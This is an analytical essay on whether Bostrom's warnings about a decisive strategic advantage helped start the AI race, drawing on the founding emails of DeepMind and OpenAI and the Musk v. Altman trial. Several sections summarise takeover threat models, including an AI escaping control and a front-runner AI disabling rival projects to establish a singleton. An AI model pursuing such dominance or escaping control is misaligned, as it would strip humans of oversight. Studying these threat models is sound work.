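# How warnings about decisive strategic advantage helped start the AI race

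## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and what the warnings are said to have caused

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, defined the term this way in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people might gain such a lead. He and some other writers on AI risk had been warning since the 2000s that whoever won this advantage, whether a company, a state or the machine itself, might keep it for good.

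Ten years after the book appeared, politicians and executives in the United States were talking about advanced AI as a race to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect examples in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to race to human-level AI. President Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. People who talk this way treat as a prize what the earlier writers had described as a danger, and they may have learned of it, directly or indirectly, from those writers' warnings. Establishing whether they did, and whether it changed what anyone built, requires evidence about particular people and decisions.

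### From intelligence explosion to singleton

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. AI might advance quickly from AGI to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

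In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good raised a worry about control in that proviso, but he did not mention rivals or a race in the passage.

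Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom thought that a good singleton could end arms races and that a bad one would ruin a whole civilization at once. He also wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology might create a singleton by using its technology to stop everyone else from catching up. The central claim was therefore in circulation years before the 2014 book that made it well known. DeepMind's founders started the London laboratory in 2010, so they cannot have taken the idea from that book.

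### Bostrom's argument

The argument in *Superintelligence* begins with how fast a system's intelligence grows. Bostrom treats this rate as the design effort going into the system divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Past a point he calls the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else together, and each gain increases the effort going into the next.

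In one of Bostrom's illustrations, people put in a constant effort c, the system becomes easier to improve in proportion to its capability I, and capability doubles every 18 months as a result (dI/dt = cI). When the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The first doubling after the crossover then takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. These numbers depend on improvement getting steadily easier, which Bostrom admits could not continue once the system neared physical limits.

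Bostrom called the transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days; a moderate one lasts months or years; and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely but did not rule it out.

The size of the lead also matters. Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, and found that the second power trailed the first by between one and sixty months. If a takeoff lasted only a few days, even a one-month lead would be decisive, because the leader would finish before the rival began. In a moderate takeoff the outcome is less obvious. Bostrom imagines a project that needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, with a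 rival six months behind. When the leader reaches superintelligence in month twelve, the rival's system is still three months short of the crossover and not far above human level.

Followers normally close such gaps by copying the leader. Bostrom replies that a leader far enough ahead may be working on methods that followers cannot absorb, may keep its secrets better, and may sabotage them. An AI system also has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach.

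In the last step, the front-runner uses its lead to disable the competing projects and establish a singleton. It might decline to do so. Bostrom discusses the precedent of the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. War would have brought appalling losses, and states seldom risk everything for an uncertain gain. Conspirators who seize power also have to fear that a smaller group among them will seize it from the rest. He thought these restraints would weaken if a single AI held the advantage, or if one state's lead were so great that it could disarm all the others without killing anyone.

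Each step is conditional, and people have disputed each one. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), notes for an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. But a causal history depends more on whether people believed the prize was real than on whether it is. According to Bostrom, a race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken, so even a project with no competitors can be in one if it does not know that it is alone. His example is the atomic bomb, which the Allies would probably have built more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close.

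In the same book, Bostrom warned against racing. He wrote that competitors who think coming second means losing everything they care about will take whatever risks they must to get ahead. He recommended early collaboration and a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A firm could honour the principle at little cost by promising everyone a share of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. A reader who finished *Superintelligence* determined to build it first was therefore acting against Bostrom's advice, although he had carefully described what the winner could gain a few chapters before giving it.

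### Two warnings with different consequences

The dominance warning is the claim that whoever builds advanced AI first could rule everyone else, while the loss-of-control warning is the claim that nobody, including the builder, may be able to control it. The two often appear in the same books and speeches, and are easy to conflate as "AI risk". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists takeover by an AI whose goals conflict with human values and world domination by people in command of an obedient AI as separate catastrophes.

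The two warnings give people different motives. Someone who accepts only the dominance warning has a motive to win the race, out of ambition or fear of who else might win. Accepting only the loss-of-control warning gives them a motive to slow the whole field instead, because the winner would suffer the same fate as everyone else and so gain nothing by winning. Rendall and colleagues describe the contrast in terms of international relations, writing that a state with superintelligence might turn an anarchic system of states into a hierarchy, but that if the superintelligence escaped control, the superintelligence itself would be at the top.

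Accepting both the dominance warning and the warning about existential risk does not determine whether someone will try to build superintelligent AI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has called it "something approaching absolute power" and also the century's number one risk, according to the online primer *Superintelligence FAQ*. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University website, urges the "Free World" to win the AGI race while averting existential risks that would remain for any winner. Both positions reflect the idea that if somebody is going to build such a system, it had better be somebody careful. This makes motives hard to identify. A founder who sped up after reading Bostrom may have wanted the advantage, wanted to keep it from a tyrant, or wanted a safety-minded team in front, and the dominance warning accounts for only some of that.

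### The causal claim, link by link

The claim that the warnings helped start the race combines several claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. People in a position to matter heard the warning. For some of them this is easy to establish. In the acknowledgements of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanks Legg, his fellow DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk, later a co-founder of OpenAI, for extensive discussions. He thanks them for clarifying his own thinking, however, so ideas may have travelled in both directions.
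2. They believed it, at least enough to count it among their reasons. Full conviction is unnecessary: a small chance of permanent domination by a rival could be reason enough.
3. They acted on it. A person can believe in the dominance prize, the lasting control that the winner is supposed to gain, and still build AI for the money or the science.
4. Their action added something that would not have happened anyway. This is the counterfactual, a comparison with the world in which nobody had given the warning, and nobody can observe that world.
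5. Their action made rivals speed up. Without this there is one more laboratory and no race. Between states the mechanism is a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind.

The atomic bomb shows that such a chain of events can happen. The physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter urging President Roosevelt to look into the matter. Roosevelt stayed sceptical even after the project had reached full scale, but the United States still built the bomb, and the Soviet Union had its own four years later.

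The chain is harder to trace with AI, partly because advocates of racing typically do not use the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* shows. A search for Bostrom's words would therefore miss much of his influence, while a search for similar ideas can overstate it. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. A strategist who knew that war but had never heard of Bostrom could have reached much the same conclusion.

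The dominance warning also could not have produced a race on its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or soon will be. The warning supplies the claim about decisive advantage and adds urgency to the claim about security. Confidence that AGI is near and suspicion of China had to come largely from other sources.

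### Rival explanations

Commercial demand is the simplest alternative explanation. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, remarked in *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the same reading group, that arms races are everywhere in a capitalist economy and that AI was already in one. A firm that expects to lose customers to a competitor has reason to hurry, whether or not it believes AI could lead to world domination.

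Scientific opportunity is another explanation for the race. Researchers pursue methods that work, and neural networks, the technique behind today's systems, had been improving as computers grew more powerful. Bostrom counted more than 150,000 scholarly papers on them published by 2014. Most of that work had nothing to do with fear of a singleton.

Rivalry between powerful states also predates the warnings. In the early 1980s Japan launched its Fifth-Generation Computer Systems Project, a public-private attempt to overtake the rest of the world with a new computing platform for AI. Several other countries followed with their own programmes, at a time when Western governments were anxiously studying Japan's economic success. All of these programmes fell short of their goals, but they show that governments will race over AI when they fear economic loss.

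Finally, some people may talk about a race because it serves their business interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against particular regulations, such as those on copyrighted material, by saying that they would hurt the United States in its contest with China. If business interest is the only motive, the speaker may not believe the talk of dominance. The warnings could still be one of the causes, because an official who hears the argument may believe it, and an argument is more persuasive when risk researchers have already made it respectable.

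These causes can also work together. Fear of a single winner might have led a few people to start a laboratory some years earlier than they otherwise would have, and customers and investors might then have driven the race.

### What the evidence can establish

Private emails are the best source for what founders had heard and what reasons they gave each other before they expected an audience. Testimony given years later, often in a lawsuit, is less reliable, and neither source can establish what would have happened without the warnings. Market data can show whether money and effort moved after a book or after a successful product, but investors with quite different motives can produce the same figures. A policy text shows which argument officials were willing to sign, though they may have chosen it after making the decision. Comparing what governments did before and after a public warning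 comes closer to testing its effect, but other events in the same months could also explain a change. Race models show what competitors would do if they believed in the prize, but not whether they believe in it. Strategic arguments address whether racing is wise rather than why people race. Of these sources, only experiments can isolate the effect of a message, by giving it to some randomly chosen participants and withholding it from others. However, the participants are rarely heads of laboratories, and a page of text is a weak substitute for years of conversation. Surveys measure how common a belief is but provide little evidence of where people got it.

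## What emails and testimony show about the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind found its first major investor through people who were warning about advanced AI. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, was seeking money to build AGI with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hardly anyone wanted to fund it, since fifty years of research had produced nothing close to a human brain. Legg, who has called AI the century's number one risk, took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to *Book Review*, an essay on the Millicosm blog about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, led a community that believed in AI's power and feared it could destroy people. He hosted an annual AI conference with money from the technology investor Peter Thiel, according to LittleSis, a database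 of links between powerful people.

Yudkowsky then introduced Hassabis to Thiel. In *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Hassabis says he prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million in DeepMind. The accounts differ on whether the two men met at the conference or at a party in Thiel's house, but in all of them Yudkowsky's circle made the connection.

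The introduction does not establish that Thiel invested because of the warnings. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on AI risk, is a better example of a worried investor. But in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

DeepMind's three founders saw the danger of AI as a reason to build it. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed more than 80 people, write that the three believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. Suleyman told them he saw no contradiction, because the goal was to reduce the technology's harms, not to stop or pause it.

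Hassabis used the same danger to win over Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX. About two years after the meeting with Thiel, they had lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria. Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people to Mars and destroyed them there, which Musk had not considered. The warning was about losing control of AI, not about a company or a state ruling the world. In theory, such a warning is a reason for everyone to slow down, but Musk soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

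### Why DeepMind sold to Google

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when big companies began to pay large sums for AI researchers. In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognized common objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered them $12 million. Hinton then held an auction. DeepMind soon dropped out, Microsoft dropped out at a higher price, and Google won with a bid of $44 million.

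By the end of that year Google and Facebook both wanted DeepMind. Metz and colleagues report that the founders required that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Google accepted them and paid $650 million. Musk had also tried to buy the company, and The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* describes a 2014 bidding war between him, Zuckerberg and Google's founders. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, posted on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, while Musk, without Thiel's support, might not have been able to raise the money.

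Concern about AI therefore shaped the terms of the sale, but it does not explain why Google wanted to buy DeepMind. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, became interested after seeing DeepMind's system play Atari games. The LessWrong review adds that Musk may have helped by boasting to Page about his own investment. If so, Musk, who had invested in DeepMind because he was worried about AI, helped bring about its sale to Google, which he would soon worry about too.

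### What Altman proposed to Musk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he compared building AI to summoning a demon. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog in February 2015 and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In public, both men repeated the warning that machines could endanger everyone but didn't mention the warning that one group could use machines to rule the rest.

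Three months later, on 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, give the technology to the world through a nonprofit, and, if the project worked, pay the staff as a start-up would. He also promised to support regulation aggressively. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

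A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for the new lab, which would try to build general AI before anyone else and devote it to "individual empowerment". He described this as the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

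Many accounts of OpenAI's origin begin with a quarrel between Musk and Page. According to Metz and colleagues, the two argued by a fire pit at Musk's 44th birthday party, in front of some other guests. Page looked forward to a world in which many kinds of intelligence competed and the best one won. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, and Musk later described the insult as the last straw. But Metz and colleagues date the party to July 2015, after Altman had proposed the lab and Musk had agreed to his outline. If that date is right, the quarrel may have hardened Musk's resolve, but it cannot have given Altman the idea. Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, however, and may have argued about AI before.

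By late November the founders were discussing what to tell the public. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any particular company, and thought this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because a figure like $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million, and other donors together gave over $90 million.

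Musk and Altman both raised the fear of concentrated power in their drafts of the announcement. On 8 December Musk wrote that OpenAI would spread the technology as widely as possible, so that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated". Altman's version said that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Musk also wrote in his message that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. He and Altman may have been sincere, but they chose this wording to recruit idealistic researchers.

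In April 2016, Musk gave his fullest explanation of why he helped found OpenAI, after a *New York Times* columnist asked him about Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears about AI hysterical. Musk told an aide that any powerful technology is a double-edged sword, and that it was wise to proceed with caution and make sure no single company or person controlled AI. "That is why we created OpenAI", he said. He has since kept to this explanation, and Fortune (2023) describes his hope that OpenAI would counter Google's dominance in AI.

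### The founders' argument and its weak points

Together, the emails contain roughly this argument. People will build AGI whatever anyone does, and Google will probably be first. Whoever is first will decide what the technology is for, and Google should not have that power. A well-funded nonprofit might get there before Google and share the results with everyone, so the safest available course is to start one. The argument also assumes that another competitor would not make AI arrive sooner or make its builders less careful, but Altman did not discuss this assumption in either email.

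Altman gave no reasons for thinking that AI was unstoppable. He and Musk had another option, a public letter about regulation, but Altman proposed holding it back until the lab was under way, partly because he expected more people to support it then. His estimate that about 50 researchers mattered most suggests the field was small enough for some coordination. But Baidu had already tried to hire Hinton's team, so any agreement to hold back would have had to include Chinese as well as American companies. Altman may have been right that AI could not be stopped, but neither man tested that claim in the emails before building a plan on it.

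The belief that Google was ahead had better support. Google owned DeepMind and had hired Hinton, and on the day of the launch Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". But Google could be ahead without being close to AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a former Google researcher who became OpenAI's chief scientist, told his co-founders in February 2016 that nobody could yet build AGI because the key ideas were missing.

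It is harder to see why Google was the wrong company to be first. Page was alarmingly indifferent to whether humans or machines prevailed, and a company with shareholders might put profit before safety. But DeepMind's founders were as worried about AI as Musk was, and some of his worry came from one of them. They had also obtained an ethics board, which first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX, with Musk and Page present. Musk was therefore helping to oversee DeepMind seven weeks after agreeing to the outline of a rival. He had no control over DeepMind once Google had bought it, and Metz and colleagues write that anger at losing it was one of his reasons for building his own lab.

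Distributing AI is also in tension with building it first. Under the June plan, five people would have settled the difficult questions about the first general AI. If that system did bring a decisive strategic advantage, those five would have held it until they chose to give it away. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, raised a version of this problem within days of OpenAI's launch, in an article excerpted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015). He said OpenAI promised a good outcome for all, "but who gets to define what the good outcome is?" He added that some of its backers were known for libertarian views that the public might not share, and that things could still go wrong without the profit motive.

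The unstated assumption about competition is the weakest. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that however dangerous DeepMind would have been on its own, a credible close competitor makes it more dangerous. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help more competitors appear, and some of them might care less about safety. The first sign that DeepMind was reacting to the competition came before OpenAI had announced itself. On the morning of 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the project, and that it had been cornering people at a research conference. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding team's initial offers were $175,000, and OpenAI added $100,000 to each the day after the launch.

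This is limited evidence for the last link in the causal chain, in which one group's action makes its rivals speed up. Altman was passing on what he had heard. The counteroffers were part of a competition for staff, and companies with no interest in superintelligence also outbid each other for good engineers. Neither Altman nor Musk mentioned any sign that DeepMind was hurrying its research or cutting back on safety.

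### "Should AI Be Open?" and Sutskever's reply

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published an objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). It opens with a parable in which some members of the elite foresee the atomic bomb around 1920 and fear that the first country to have it will rule the world. They set up their own project, discover a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, and post the instructions to every household so that no country can monopolize it. A badly made bomb then destroys half the planet, and within a week the whole planet is gone.

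At OpenAI's launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil" if he used their software. Altman replied that many AIs working together to stop the occasional bad actor was far more likely than a single AI becoming a billion times more powerful than anything else. Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain to worry about. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first and saves time by skipping the tests. In his view, the best hope had been that the most talented researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world decides how soon the AI is used.

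Alexander then argues that OpenAI's strategy of openness works best if AI improves slowly and does what its owners want, which is also when it is least needed. Many people would then have systems of similar strength. Sharing would prevent one owner from gaining too much power, but competitors and governments would probably prevent that anyway, much as they limited Microsoft's dominance. If AI improves very fast and still obeys, someone could overpower the United States military before the government noticed, which is a good reason not to publish the method. If AI improves very fast and is hard to control, there would be hardly any time in which people "have" their AIs at all, and publication would only make the first one more likely to be unsafe.

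Alexander's argument is strong against publishing everything but weaker as a dismissal of the dominance warning. He writes that Google taking over the world would not be comparable to the likely destruction of the human race, and he speculates that Page, with a superintelligent adviser and no scarcity, might rule tolerably well. But Bostrom had argued that a bad singleton could ruin a whole civilization, which is not obviously a much smaller loss than extinction. Alexander also gives no probabilities, and a likely dictatorship may deserve more attention than an unlikely extinction.

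Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who was campaigning for transparency in AI, questioned a different step. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If he was right, Dr. Amoral would have to be rich as well as have the download. Hibbard wanted to turn public opinion against large secret projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community too, and thought that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

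Bostrom took a middle position on openness. In the abstract of a paper on the subject, quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), he wrote that sharing safety measures and goals would plausibly do good. But sharing source code, science and perhaps capabilities could make competition closer, and so increase the chance that nobody could win the race while taking any precautions. He acknowledged in the paper that closer competition would also make a single developer less likely to monopolize the benefits, and cited this as one of OpenAI's stated motives. Bostrom, who had written the best-known warning about dominance, was by then telling readers that one remedy for it could make loss of control more likely.

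On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is blacked out in the published emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and told him that openness would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his fellow OpenAI founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later. He correctly summarized the worry that if AI improves very fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".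 Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever's answer addresses the danger of handing a finished design to Dr. Amoral, but it also abandons much of what Altman had told Levy three weeks earlier, that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Altman's defence against Dr. Evil depended on many people having AIs of similar strength. If OpenAI shares the benefits but keeps the science, other people receive what the system produces but have no system of their own with which to resist its owner. OpenAI then becomes a closed laboratory that hopes to be first and promises to share the benefits, which is close to how DeepMind's founders already saw themselves. Brockman made a milder version of Sutskever's point that March, when he told a *Wired* fact-checker that in the long run it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

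None of the founders replied in that exchange to Alexander's larger complaint that the field was giving up on cooperation. After talking to people in AI, Alexander had the impression that competition was heating up faster than anyone had expected, and he thought OpenAI looked like a desperate response. His account is second-hand, but he wrote it within a week of the launch, and he described the race as already under way. That is evidence against the idea that OpenAI started the race, though OpenAI may have made it worse.

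### Private emails, a trial and a remark on Twitter

The founders wrote the 2015 emails before their dispute began, so they were not trying to strengthen their side of it. But Altman was asking for help from Musk, a rich man whose fears were publicly known, and he would naturally have chosen the reasons most likely to persuade him. His message of 25 May is therefore better evidence of what motivated Musk than of what motivated Altman. Much of the discussion was also never written down. Musk suggested a conversation, and a dinner with Altman and several researchers followed that summer, but the only accounts of what was said there come from the participants' memories.

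The lawsuit then affected which emails became public and when. OpenAI released the first batch in March 2024, after Musk had sued, and used it to argue that he had supported its efforts to raise money. The timeline in a second collection, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), starts in November 2015 with Musk questioning the nonprofit structure. It therefore omits the messages of May and June 2015, which the Tech Emails Files, a searchable archive, lists under *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI's selection covers who wanted control of the company in much more detail than why they thought the world needed it.

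Musk accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". After a three-week trial in 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims, as Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports. The jury never reached the merits, according to an Associated Press report published by WTOP. The claims concerned breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the court made no finding on whether fear of Google was sincere or wise.

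At the trial, Musk had reason to describe OpenAI's founding as charitable, and the defendants had reason to say he had wanted a business that he controlled. Both sides attacked the witnesses' honesty. Altman, asked whether he was an honest person, first said "I believe so", and Musk complained that OpenAI's lawyer was trying to trick him. Testimony is more trustworthy where a document supports it or where a witness admits something awkward. Brockman testified that OpenAI was at first going to be a research arm of Y Combinator, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, and Altman's emails confirm it. Brockman also went over an old fundraising email in which he named Musk and Thiel among the donors and said that he was giving $100,000 himself, though he never gave the money.

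Under the Y Combinator plan, Altman had a building, a source of pay and a list of people to recruit before Musk agreed to anything. Some kind of laboratory might well have opened without Musk, though with less money and publicity, and without his calls to hesitant recruits. Outsiders have no comparable set of emails for DeepMind's early history. They depend on interviews the founders gave after becoming famous, including the more than thirty hours Hassabis spent with Mallaby, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Because the founders gave these interviews knowing that DeepMind had succeeded, they may have remembered more foresight than they had.

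In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The compliment was barbed, since Yudkowsky thought AGI would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky had already condemned OpenAI in 2021, writing that its launch had destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation and made people fight over who would own the technology.

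Altman's claim about DeepMind fits what Metz and colleagues found. His claim about OpenAI rests on his word. He knew his own reasons, but Yudkowsky's name does not appear in the published emails from 2015, in which Altman and Musk discuss Google. Hinton and his two students are stronger candidates than Yudkowsky for having done the most to accelerate AGI. Their paper showed a neural network that worked, which led Google, Microsoft and Baidu to bid against each other in 2012, two years before *Superintelligence* appeared.

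## How fear of a single winner shaped OpenAI's conduct and the labs that followed

Within three months of OpenAI's launch, fear of a single winner was shaping how much its founders offered new researchers. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that on 21 February 2016, Brockman asked Musk for guidance on job offers. OpenAI was offering new researchers $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, while Facebook had made one researcher a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year. Musk told Brockman to go higher, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

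The dominance warning and a spending decision rarely appear in the same message. The fear affected how much Musk was prepared to spend, and he set no limit. But it did not cause the high salaries, which Google and Facebook were paying anyway.

Three days earlier, Musk had guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He also wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That may be wise for one firm, but if every laboratory does it, each will think the others are closer to AGI than they are, and all will hurry, as the Allies did when they overestimated Germany's progress on the bomb.

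### An "overwhelming hardware advantage"

By the summer of 2017, Sutskever thought OpenAI badly needed more computing power. For years a large cluster had let a laboratory run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university group could still keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to make hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips researchers use to train neural networks, work together on one experiment. Sutskever estimated that, as a result, a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000.

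On 12 July he sent Musk and Brockman a plan for OpenAI to get 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, for at most $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year, and then increase its hardware spending exponentially. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a start-up that OpenAI was discussing a merger with. He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

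Most of this is an engineering argument, and someone who cared only about the science would also have asked for the 5,000 GPUs. But exclusive access to Cerebras would have kept some of the best chips from everyone else, which is an odd aim for a laboratory that had promised to stop the power of AI from becoming concentrated. That aim makes sense if whoever is ahead at the end will set the terms and OpenAI is the safest candidate for that position.

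Nine days later, Musk sent his colleagues a *New York Times* article about China's ambitions in AI. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely. He proposed a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and then a "Government project", with question marks in place of a date.

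OpenAI's leaders also discussed using governments' fear of one another to raise money. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a *New Yorker* investigation quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, describes a proposal that staff called the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which all nations had to give OpenAI money, because refusing would be dangerous for any one of them. Executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor, and abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious. If Clark's account is right, the founders understood that the prospect of dominance through AI could set states against each other, and for a while they saw this as a way to raise money.

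### Whether Musk could become the dictator

Turning OpenAI into a company meant deciding who would control it. According to Brockman, Musk wanted 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. Musk told Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to fall to about a quarter of the votes as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who advised OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever seemed to have one non-negotiable condition, which was that no single person could have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that her summary of their concerns was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

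Sutskever and Brockman nearly gave in anyway. On 20 September, a day after considering a final commitment, they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world. They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, so they did not want the new company to be set up in a way that would let Musk become a dictator himself. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Nine minutes later, Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

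This email is the most credible of the founders' statements about concentrated power because sending it risked driving away a donor they depended on, whereas the language of the launch announcement had helped them recruit. The email also included an awkward admission that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they were thinking about the value of their shares.

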